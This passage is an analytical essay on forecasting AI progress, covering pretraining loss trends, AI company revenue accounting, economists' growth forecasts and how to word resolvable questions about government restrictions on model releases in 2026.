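Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate the loss, also called log-perplexity. For each token in a text, the tester takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. The loss is the average of these values. A probability of 50% gives a value of 0.69, and 25% gives 1.39.

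*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) analyses OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models, all measured on the same text from OpenAI's own code. It fits two straight lines that meet in February 2026, leaving an unreleased internal model out of the fit. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) explains that, under a standard scaling law, loss follows a power law in compute. Each tenfold increase in compute then lowers loss by less than the one before, so steady growth in compute should have made loss fall more slowly over time.

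Fitting two lines to 13 points can show a change of speed where none exists. When Ho and colleagues tested a similar method on simulated capability scores with no acceleration, it detected acceleration 38% of the time. But they were looking for a doubling of speed, and a sevenfold change is much harder to attribute to noise.

Measurement problems could still distort the curve. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that the test text is small and that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change may have hidden some early progress, but it came too early to explain the 2026 drop. The philosopher Toby Ord also raised the concern that newer models would do better on a test made of code because they train on more of it. In Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve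 52%*, a study of 19 openly available models, results on code and on web text were closely correlated. That makes Ord's explanation less likely, although OpenAI's models may differ.

A simpler explanation is that a backlog of research took effect all at once. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research to a model around March 2026. On METR's figures, loss has fallen by about 0.12 in the nine months since February. Adding the small improvement from the previous two years and averaging over all 33 months gives about 0.06 a year, which is almost three times the earlier rate rather than seven times. A forecaster who accepts gw's account should expect the decline to slow once the backlog is used up.

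Anthropic responded on 4 December. Kaplan published the company's own loss curve and explained why loss is an incomplete measure. It doesn't include gains from reinforcement learning, and developers can change it by choosing different training setups or test formats. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, explains that each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels. It also lists scores on a capability index for several OpenAI models:

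| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Someone tracking only loss would have concluded that OpenAI made little progress from 2023 to 2025.

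Ivanov estimated how much of the progress in AI capabilities isn't reflected in loss. In a regression of capability scores on loss and release date, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 6.9 points a year among models with the same loss. The best open models' scores rose by 13.3 points a year, so improvements that loss doesn't capture account for about 52% of the total, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. The share could be different at the leading companies, which keep their models closed.

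Although loss has fallen faster, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two capability indices show no break in trend. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, the text they generate while working on an answer. Another possibility is that pretraining sped up just as gains from other training slowed. In either case, multiplying an estimate of overall efficiency growth by seven would be a mistake.

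### How far disclosure narrows the range

Loss curves alone don't give a rate of algorithmic progress, because neither company published the compute behind each point. The table below shows what METR's figure of 0.156 a year would imply under different invented assumptions:

| Fall in loss from ten times more compute | Yearly growth in compute | Implied yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3-fold | about 440-fold |
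| 0.10 | 3-fold | about 12-fold |
| 0.10 | 10-fold | about 3.6-fold |

The last row would describe a year in which algorithms improved at an ordinary rate while compute grew exceptionally fast. Raschka has asked for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would help considerably in distinguishing these cases.

It would be even better for companies to disclose a set of small training runs, repeated every year at several sizes with that year's methods. These runs would show directly how much compute helps, whether gains grow with scale, and how much methods improve each year. In the 2025 paper, the range of 1- to 50-fold came largely from uncertainty about k. Fixing k at the value from the first LLaMA family narrows the range to 2- to 10-fold. Companies could also test their models on a shared, unpublished text, scored per character so that the choice of tokens doesn't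 affect the result. According to oaoage, Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and others.

For now, a 50% range of about 4- to 12-fold a year seems defensible for frontier progress, including gains from better data and all stages of training. The lower end matches the estimate from Llama 2. The upper end is slightly above the 10.6-fold estimate that assumes training compute has grown only 2.5-fold a year. The new loss data make rates below 2-fold a year less plausible for leading developers, but they do little to limit the upper end. A forecast for catch-up should be higher and wider, perhaps 6- to 40-fold a year.

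Catch-up is also easier to turn into a forecasting question that can be resolved. The organisers could ask for the smallest training compute of any model that reaches a stated score by a stated date, and name the database they will use to settle the answer. They would have to say whether a model trained on another model's outputs counts and, if so, whether the total includes the other model's compute.

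## AI company revenue and economic growth

Better algorithms and more compute affect the economy only if people pay for the resulting models and get more done with them. Forecasters learn within months how much people pay, because AI companies regularly report their sales to investors and journalists publish the figures. Effects on output and jobs take years to appear in national statistics, and even then nobody can observe how the economy would have grown without AI. AI revenue is also small relative to the world economy. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at just over $100 billion a year in August 2026, roughly a thousandth of the world economy.

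### A forecast that was half the result

Respondents to AI Digest's survey predicted most benchmark scores for 2025 well, but their revenue forecasts were far too low. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Annualised revenue is the revenue of a recent period, usually a month, scaled up to a full year.

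Other forecasters made the same mistake. Seven people answered Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024), with a median of $15.7 billion and a 50% range of $8.7–29.8 billion. When Metaculus (2025) repeated the question in February, nine people gave a median of $18.2 billion and a range of $13.8–26.2 billion. The result was above both ranges. In billions of dollars, the first range has the better interval score (23.5 against 29.3, where lower is better) because it missed by less. On natural logarithms, which suit fast-growing quantities better, the second range has the better score, 1.24 against 1.31. An organiser who chooses the scale after seeing the result could therefore choose the winner.

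AI Digest's median may have been low because some respondents misread the question and forecast total revenue for 2025 instead of annualised December revenue, which is much higher when sales grow quickly. A group of companies whose annualised revenue grows at a steady rate from $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion over a year takes in about $15 billion during that year, close to the median forecast of $16 billion. Similarly, OpenAI's annualised revenue was $20 billion at the start of 2026, but Quartz (2026) reports audited revenue of $13.07 billion for 2025.

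Ajeya Cotra, who forecast about $17 billion, did misread the question in this way, but concluded that the mistake had probably not mattered because the forecast was a multiple of the survey's baseline, which was an annualised figure. Few of the other respondents seem to have misread the question. Epoch AI examined 33 written explanations and found that nine referred to annualised revenue, two clearly referred to the full year, and 22 were too vague to classify.

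The baseline itself was too low. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025) lists its parts: $3.6 billion for OpenAI, $1 billion for Anthropic and $0.1 billion for xAI, or $4.7 billion in total. The OpenAI figure dated from August 2024. By the end of that year OpenAI had reached about $5.5 billion and Anthropic about $0.9 billion, so a current baseline would have been about $6.4 billion. The forecast can be redone with that number:

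| Baseline | Growth during 2025 | Forecast for the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| $4.7 billion | 3.4-fold, as the median implies | $16 billion |
| $6.4 billion | 2-fold | $12.8 billion |
| $6.4 billion | 3-fold | $19.2 billion |
| $6.4 billion | 3.4-fold | $21.8 billion |
| $6.4 billion | 4.8-fold, the actual rate | $30.4 billion |

The result was 1.9 times the median forecast. The outdated baseline accounts for a factor of 1.36 and faster growth for a factor of 1.40, so each explains about half the miss. Epoch AI gives more weight to growth, because many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple. The baseline's share would also be smaller if some respondents noticed the August date and allowed for 16 months of growth instead of 12.

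The figures on the survey page supported a higher forecast. OpenAI's annualised revenue had risen from $1.6 billion in December 2023 to $3.6 billion in August 2024, a rate of 3.4-fold a year. Anthropic's had risen from $0.1 billion in September 2023 to a projected $1 billion at the end of 2024, or 6.3-fold a year. Continuing each trend from the date of its last figure gives about $18 billion for OpenAI and $6 billion for Anthropic by the end of 2025. The total of about $24 billion is still too low, but it is much closer to the actual revenue than $16 billion. A respondent who applied one growth rate to the combined baseline would have missed both the difference in dates and Anthropic's faster growth.

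### Why OpenAI's revenue fell by $20 billion in a news report

In September 2026, news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $70 billion. On 8 October, Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put it at $50 billion. OpenAI had produced the higher figure for investors who wanted to compare it with Anthropic, which counts sales through cloud companies differently, so the lower figure did not reflect a fall in revenue.

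Suppose a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud company, which keeps $16 and passes on $84. The AI company can record $100 of revenue and a $16 expense (gross counting) or $84 of revenue (net counting). Its profit is the same either way. Under accounting rules, it counts gross if it is the principal in the sale, meaning that it controls the service and is responsible for delivering it, and net if it is only an agent for the cloud company. Anthropic considers itself the principal and counts gross. OpenAI counts some partner sales net. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) quotes Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, who says that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, so neither figure is necessarily wrong.

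Switching between gross and net counting would change the two companies' revenue by very different amounts. KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic paid its partners about 16% of the revenue it earned through them, and that this revenue was half of its total in 2025. Net counting would therefore lower Anthropic's revenue by about 8%, in line with the 6–10% that a source gave Axios. Gross counting raises OpenAI's revenue by 40%, probably mainly because OpenAI receives a much smaller share of each partner sale. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO* reports that OpenAI records only its 20% share of sales through Microsoft's Azure cloud. If the whole $20 billion difference came from such sales, customers would be spending $25 billion a year on them, of which OpenAI would record $5 billion.

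A forecast of which company will earn more, and by how much, needs to count both companies' revenue the same way. In early September, the reported figures were about $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. The gap is roughly $20 billion if both are counted net, and about $9 billion if both are counted gross, using the 40% increase that OpenAI's September figures imply.

Even the method of converting recent sales to a yearly figure can vary. Reuters describes the method as multiplying one month's revenue by 12. The Decoder reports that both companies multiply four weeks' revenue by 13, and that Anthropic adds its monthly subscriptions times 12. If daily sales are constant, multiplying a month's revenue by 12 gives a figure 11% higher for January than for a 28-day February. That difference matters little for a company that quadruples its revenue in a year, but it could change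 the answer to a question about whether revenue will pass a round number.

An acquisition can also change what a company's revenue includes. After AI Digest wrote its question, xAI bought the social network X, whose advertising revenue has little to do with AI. AI Digest decided to estimate xAI's AI revenue itself, although the question asked for publicly reported figures.

### What audited accounts change

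Companies that sell shares to the public must publish audited annual accounts and explain how they recognise revenue. Anthropic took the first step towards such a sale on 26 October, when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Axios expects regulators to also release their correspondence with Anthropic, which should show how the company justified counting revenue gross.

Filings give forecasters a fixed period and a named document, and companies face penalties if the figures are false. Filings don't make OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue comparable, because the companies count revenue differently and both methods comply with American accounting rules. Filings also cover a past period, so if sales are growing, the revenue they report is lower at a yearly rate than current annualised revenue. Anthropic's revenue for the second quarter of 2026 was $11.5 billion, or $46 billion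 at a yearly rate, and by July its annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. A forecasting question that switches from press reports to filings therefore needs a new baseline.

Profit is even harder to define. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the company's reported loss of about $80 billion to an accounting rule that required it to raise the stated value of notes that investors can exchange for shares as those shares became more valuable. Anthropic's cash flow in the first half of the year was positive, at $3.9 billion. A question about whether Anthropic "makes a profit" could therefore resolve either way, depending on which figure is used.

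### Revenue at the end of 2026

In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the three companies' annualised revenue would reach $110 billion in December, with a one-in-five chance of less than $60 billion and the same chance of more than $300 billion. Cotra described this as roughly a fivefold increase, but $110 billion is 3.6 times the 2025 figure of $30.5 billion that Cotra used. A fivefold increase would give about $150 billion.

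The higher number now looks closer. You and Bye estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $105 billion by August. Reuters' sources said Anthropic expected to reach $100 billion by the end of the year. OpenAI was near $50 billion in September. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter. A 50% range of about $125–155 billion seems defensible if each company keeps its own accounting method. Counting OpenAI's sales gross would add about $20 billion, two-thirds of that range's width.

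Extending trend lines would have underestimated Anthropic's revenue. Epoch AI found that steady exponential growth fitted both companies' past revenue almost perfectly, with weak evidence that Anthropic had slowed to sevenfold growth a year since July 2025. Sevenfold growth from $9 billion at the end of 2025 gives $63 billion a year later, and Anthropic passed that in July 2026. Even when a curve fits past revenue closely, a new product can change the growth rate. You and Bye think coding agents may have become useful enough around the end of 2025 to cause a burst of sales.

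Such a burst may fade as the remaining customers adopt the product, or better models may open up further kinds of work. You and Bye point out that if revenue kept tripling every year, it would equal today's world economy in about six years, though they don't present this as a forecast. A range for 2030 therefore has to allow for a sharp slowdown, while a range for next year can stay closer to recent growth.

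### What economists expect

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average. Fewer than one in thirty of the 4,866 experts they contacted took part. The economists who answered were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers weighted their answers by experience and continent.

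Participants first read three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030:

- With slow progress, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- With moderate progress, AI can do almost all five-day programming jobs, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- With rapid progress, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and automated researchers finish years of work in months or days.

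The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people, but companies might still be slow to use it. The average economist gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

Participants then forecast the American economy twice over: with no assumption about AI, and for each scenario in turn. These are the economists' medians:

| | Recent value | 2030 | 2030 if rapid | 2050 | 2050 if rapid |
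|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Yearly growth in output per hour | 1.9% | 2.0% | 3.2% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Yearly growth in total factor productivity | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% |

The growth rates are five-year averages. Total factor productivity is the output that labour and capital don't explain.

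The typical economist's 80% range for GDP growth up to 2030 was 1.0–4.0%, or 1.2–5.5% if AI progress is rapid. The pooled distribution gives slightly wider ranges of 0.7–4.6% and 1.2–6.4%. Economists' median forecast for unemployment in 2030 was 5%, rising to only 6% with rapid progress because they expected many people who lose their jobs to stop looking for work. Karger and colleagues compared the slow and rapid scenarios and estimate that rapid progress would remove about 10 million people from the workforce by 2050.

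These are modest effects for an AI that outperforms people at most tasks. In their written reasons, the economists mention the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity, shortages of energy and chips, and an ageing population. AI specialists expected growth of 5.3% in 2050 if progress is rapid, well above the economists' 3.5% but far below the 30% that some writers on AI have discussed. Karger and colleagues suggest that their survey may have encouraged caution by displaying historical data prominently. Even so, the economists' forecast of 2.5% for 2030 was higher than eight of nine forecasts by governments, banks and other institutions.

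### Uncertainty within and between the forecasters

Karger and colleagues split the variance of the economists' GDP forecasts for 2030 with the same law that separates uncertainty from disagreement in LEAP's forecasts, applying it to scenarios as well as people:

| | Each economist's own uncertainty | Disagreement between economists |
|---|---|---|
| About growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 16.1% |
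| About which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 0.3% |

Disagreement makes up about 16% of the variance, compared with about half across LEAP's questions. It reaches 40% for forecasts of the share of adults in the workforce in 2050.

The scenarios explain little of the variance because economists expect growth to differ by only about one percentage point between the rapid scenario and the others. With a 14% chance of rapid progress, that difference contributes 0.14 × 0.86 × 1² = 0.12 to a total variance of 1.49² = 2.2, or about 5%. If economists had expected rapid progress to raise growth by ten points, the scenarios would have explained most of the variance.

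Karger and colleagues conclude that economists' GDP forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about what capable AI would do to the economy, and hardly at all because they disagree about how soon it will arrive. This contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham, who had argued that the main disagreement was about AI itself. For the economists in the sample, the evidence favours Karger and colleagues, with some reservations. Two economists who assume "rapid progress" may imagine quite different AI systems, and the calculation counts the resulting difference as a disagreement about economics. The researchers also had to discard 11–21% of the economists' answers, depending on the question, because their overall and rapid-progress forecasts were inconsistent under the fitted curves. The sample probably included few people who expect far more extreme AI.

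### Forecasts that depend on a scenario

A conditional forecast resolves only if its condition comes true. Suppose an economist predicts growth of 3.3% if progress is rapid and 2.0% if it is slow. If progress turns out to be slow and the economy grows by 2.1%, the organisers can score the second forecast but have to cancel the first, because nobody can observe the growth that rapid progress would have brought. If the economists' probabilities are right, there is an 86% chance that their forecasts for rapid progress will never resolve. Forecasters also have little reason to work hard on an answer that probably won't count.

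Researchers can still check conditional forecasts for consistency. Weighting the economists' median forecast for each of the three scenarios by that scenario's probability gives 0.39 × 2.0 + 0.47 × 2.6 + 0.14 × 3.3 = 2.5%, the same as their overall median. Karger and colleagues ran similar checks on each participant and invited those with contradictory answers to revise them. Forecasts can pass these checks and still be inaccurate.

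Even if AI does progress rapidly, resolving these forecasts will take judgement. The scenarios combine software with robotics, and many participants expected software to advance faster. If it does, someone will have to decide whether very capable software and much less capable robots count as rapid progress. The scenarios also describe AI at the end of 2030, while the GDP forecast covers 2025–2029, so abilities that arrive in 2030 would satisfy the condition too late to affect the GDP being forecast.

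Even a correct conditional forecast would not show that AI caused the growth, because a world with rapid AI progress might also have more investment or looser regulation. Karger and colleagues make this point about their estimate of 10 million lost workers, which compares two scenarios that could differ in more than AI progress.

### What economic statistics can show

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes its first estimate of a quarter's GDP about a month after the quarter ends. It issues two more estimates over the next two months and keeps revising the figure for years. Its first estimate of annualized quarterly growth has differed from the latest one by more than a percentage point on average, in either direction. That exceeds the 0.8 points that economists expect rapid AI progress to add by 2030. Most of these quarterly errors cancel out over five years.

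Ordinary booms and recessions are a bigger obstacle. If growth typically strays from its trend by two percentage points in a single year, and these deviations are independent from year to year, a five-year average typically strays by 2/√5 = 0.9 points. A single recession could hide the whole effect of rapid AI progress, and a strong recovery could be mistaken for it. AI can also raise GDP before it makes anyone more productive, because building a data centre counts as investment.

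Productivity figures are closer to what AI is supposed to change, but statisticians calculate them from other uncertain numbers. If output grows by 2.4% and hours worked by 0.5%, output per hour grows by about 1.9%. Lowering output growth by 0.3 points lowers productivity growth by the same amount, which is three times the increase that economists expect by 2030. Calculating total factor productivity also requires an estimate of capital, so errors in that estimate affect it too.

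Employers' monthly job reports arrive sooner, but their revisions can also be large. In August 2024 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics announced that it had probably overcounted jobs in March of that year by 818,000, and its final correction lowered the count by 598,000. Losing 10 million workers by 2050 would mean losing about 400,000 a year, which is less than that correction.

So far, the national figures do not show a clear effect of AI. The share of adults working or looking for work fell from 62.6% in January 2025 to about 62% in February 2026. If it kept falling at that rate, it would reach about 59.8% by the start of 2030, close to what the economists forecast if AI progress is rapid. But an ageing population and lower immigration also reduce the share, so a fall to 59.8% would be poor evidence of rapid AI progress.

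Comparisons between groups of workers are more informative. Karger and colleagues cite a study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, which found a 13% relative fall in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. In an August 2026 update, the three economists put the gap at 19%. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall among young workers in Denmark, but it was not clearly related to whether their employers had adopted AI. A third study found that wages in exposed American sectors had not fallen, and a fourth found that the mix of occupations was broadly stable.

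The Danish result is a strong reason not to attribute the whole American gap to AI, since higher interest rates or a slump in technology hiring could affect the same young workers. Comparing employers that adopt AI with similar ones that don't helps separate these causes, but it can't measure the total effect on jobs. A company that adopts AI may take customers from competitors that never used it, and those competitors may then cut jobs.

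## Laws, treaties and government restrictions

GDP has a unit, even if statisticians revise the figure for years. Many questions about AI governance concern things without one, such as whether a government will block a product or how strict its rules are. Forecasters can make such matters resolvable in three ways:

- They can give a probability for a defined event. A Metaculus page by sandman (2025) shows a 25% chance that a US law, regulation or executive order will require safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029.
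- They can forecast a count or a date, such as how many models governments will block in a year, or when they will first block one. Percentiles work here as they do for revenue or compute.
- They can forecast a score on a constructed scale, which somebody designs because no natural unit exists.

A forecast of a defined event can still be uninformative if the event is too broad. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States implement new or expanded export controls* covers AI chips, cloud access to AI computing, and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Under that wording, a rule change for any one of the three is enough, so a high probability doesn't necessarily mean that forecasters expect controls on weights.

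### What a stringency score leaves undefined

Suppose an expert forecasts "regulatory stringency 3 out of 10, range 1 to 8". Nobody could check this forecast, because the expert hasn't specified the country, the date, or how a 3 differs from a 4. The expert also hasn't specified who will assign the score, whether informal pressure counts, or how likely the outcome is to fall between 1 and 8.

Events in the United States in June 2026 show how much the definition matters. An executive order of 2 June set up voluntary government testing of new models and stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls against two models that Anthropic had just released. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes a system of case-by-case interventions without clear rules, and Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created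 a De Facto Licensing System* calls the testing programme voluntary in name only. A scorer might give the country a 2 based on the written law but a 6 based on what companies were free to do. The expert's range of 1 to 8 could reflect uncertainty about what the government will do or about what the scorer will count.

A constructed scale works better if an outside body publishes the scoring rules and applies them every year. LEAP's ninth survey used one such scale, the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, to ask how many of the world's ten largest economies will be classified as authoritarian in 2040. China and Russia are classified that way now, and the median expert expects little change. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives about a 25% chance that the number will reach four or more. The index still depends on its assessors' judgement, but forecasters know who will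 decide and can study past scores.

AI regulation is easier to forecast if the single score is split into several questions:

1. Will a federal statute in force on 31 December 2028 require developers to obtain government approval before they release a general-purpose AI model?
2. How many general-purpose models will US agencies block or restrict by legally binding order during 2028, according to published orders or company statements?
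3. How many will companies withhold or restrict during 2028 at the government's request, without an order?
4. For new models from four named companies in 2028, what will be the median delay between release in the United States and release in the European Union?

An expert who had answered "3" might now give a 10% probability for the first question and 50% ranges of 0–1 and 1–4 models for the second and third. These invented answers describe a government that rarely legislates but often intervenes, which the single score would not have shown. Researchers have already collected comparable data for the fourth question. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, examines how often companies delayed language model releases in Europe and whether regulation was the cause, using 375 releases between June 2018 and May 2026.

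Forecasters can predict how strict a restriction will be by giving a probability for each of several increasingly strict thresholds. Metaculus' *Will the US restrict transfer of trained AI models before 2026* uses such thresholds. Its 13 forecasters gave an 89% chance that the US would deny models to some entities, 85% that it would deny them to up to 99 countries, and 10% that it would deny them to 100 or more. The drop from 85% to 10% shows that they expected the policy to stop short of 100 countries, and each threshold can resolve separately.

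Forecast questions about policy also need a public source to resolve them. The White House finalised its testing framework in August 2026 but has not released it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that it is unclear even which models the framework covers. Forecasters can resolve a question about a restriction that a company announces, but they might never be able to resolve one about what the framework requires.

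### When will a government restrict a release?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of LEAP's ninth survey, which the institute ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 with experts, superforecasters and members of the public. One question was when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance that this would happen by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave 50% by 2030.

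The span from 2028 to 2034 is a typical expert's 50% range and, as with work hours, leaves out disagreement between experts.

Those who expected an early restriction cited Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived. They also cited Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, which was due to take effect in August 2026 and lets the European Commission require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Those who expected a later restriction argued that voluntary restraint by companies makes state action unnecessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company may publish it.

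For one of the survey's other events, the institute separated whether it would happen from when. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. If such an event occurs, the median expert gave a 50% chance that it would come by 2035. Multiplying the two gives about a 31% chance by 2035. Quoting only the median date would suggest that the event is certain to happen.

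### Two restrictions in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models*), and the survey closed the next day. On 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including US residents and Anthropic employees (Anthropic, 2026, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*). The order did not require a general shutdown, but Anthropic turned the models off for everyone to be sure of complying (CADE Project, *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*). The government lifted the controls on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and access began to return the next day.

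By then, in a second case, the National Cyber Director's office and the Office of Science and Technology Policy had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, as Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports. On 26 June, OpenAI gave access to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI released the model broadly on 9 July.

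The wording that the institute published can be applied to both cases one condition at a time:

| Condition | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The US, the UK or the EU acts | Yes, the Commerce Department | Yes, two White House offices |
| The action restricts the system | Yes, by a binding directive | Unclear, since OpenAI agreed to a request |
| It affects the initial public release | No, Fable 5 was already public | Yes, OpenAI had planned open access |
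| The grounds are safety | Probably | Probably |

The institute ruled that the directive of 12 June does not count because it came after the release. This is correct on the wording, and Anthropic wrote of "recalling a commercial model". Mythos 5 is a slightly harder case because a note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes it as a special release with limited distribution. The general public had never had access to it, but the directive did not stop a public launch either, since none was planned.

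The condition about grounds can be read in more than one way. The government cited national security, and Anthropic understood the concern to be about a way to bypass the safeguards that keep people from using Fable 5 for hacking. Most readers would call that a safety concern, but an organiser who uses "safety" only for accidents would not.

A resolver who relied on press summaries could have reached the opposite conclusion. PYMNTS, a business news site, wrote that the controls had blocked Anthropic "from releasing its new product", although the product had been on sale for three days.

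GPT-5.6 is closer to what the panel had in mind, and the institute said it would watch the case. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* states that the company limited the preview at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this bad news and said the company had planned an open launch, so the request changed the release. The Center for American Progress argues that the treatment of Anthropic two weeks earlier was an implicit threat. But the institute's explanation of its ruling refers to a directive that restricts a release, and OpenAI is not known to have received one. On a strict reading, the answer is therefore "no", even though the public had to wait.

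The assessment of the forecasts depends heavily on whether GPT-5.6 counts as a qualifying event. If it does, something the median expert placed around 2030 happened 16 days after the survey closed. Spreading the typical expert's 25% probability evenly over the period up to the end of 2028 gives about a 1% chance of a qualifying event in any one month. If GPT-5.6 doesn't count, the forecasts are still unresolved and the range looks as reasonable as before.

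Panelists could not have known about either action, but they could have known about the conditions that led to them. Anthropic had announced the hacking abilities of Mythos in April. The executive order appeared in the survey's third week, and lawyers immediately disagreed about its force. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, regretted that it did not make review compulsory, while Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, stressed how much discretion it left to the executive. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a discussion on LessWrong, includes the view that the order was a step towards licensing. Panelists who answered in May had not seen the order or the reactions to it, so the institute could check whether those who answered after 2 June gave earlier dates.

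### The same events under other wordings

Other forecasting platforms define a restriction differently. On Manifold, a play-money prediction market, *Will a government mandate restrict access to an OpenAI or xAI model* stood at 40% in June for a restriction before 2027. It covers both public and unreleased models, but a restriction counts only if the company is legally required to act. Metaculus' *Will the US restrict access outside the US to some APIs* (2023) covered access from abroad to AI models through programming interfaces and had a deadline at the end of 2025.

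A third event tests the wordings from the other side. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed its newest model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. The company made this decision itself. The table ignores the deadlines and Manifold's restriction to two companies:

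| Event | LEAP | Manifold | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No | Yes | Probably yes |
| Limited preview of GPT-5.6 | Unclear | No | Unclear |
| Anthropic's own delay | No | No | No |

LEAP's wording excludes the withdrawal of a model with hundreds of millions of users, and Manifold's excludes a launch that a company postponed at the government's request. It would be better to ask separately about orders before release, orders after release, and requests that companies accept. The three probabilities would probably differ widely, and an organiser could still combine them.

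### How the date of a law can mislead

A forecaster who read the EU AI Act in 2025 would have found that most of its duties for high-risk AI used in areas such as hiring and credit would apply from 2 August 2026. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the date was 2 August 2027. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

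The answer "2 August 2026" therefore matched the Act's text in 2025 but was wrong about when companies would have to comply. A question about a law can refer to its adoption, its entry into force, the date its duties apply or the first penalty under it, and these can be years apart. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, so a question about whether the EU "has a law on high-risk AI" would have resolved as "yes" more than three years before the first high-risk duties apply.

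Quartiles are a poor way to describe uncertainty about whether a law will be delayed. Suppose a forecaster gave a 60% chance that the duties would apply on time and a 40% chance of a delay of at least a year. The 25th percentile and the median would both be 2 August 2026, and the 75th percentile would be August 2027 or later. That range appears to cover the months in between, which the forecaster considers almost impossible. It is clearer to state the probability of a delay and then give a range for its length. The European Commission had proposed the postponement in November 2025, so forecasters had eight months to raise their probability of a delay.

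A law's effects can also start before the law applies, or never appear. A company may prepare early, or withhold a product from Europe because it is unsure what the rules will require. GovAI measures such an effect directly by counting delayed releases, but someone must still judge whether the law caused each delay.

### A range around a single probability

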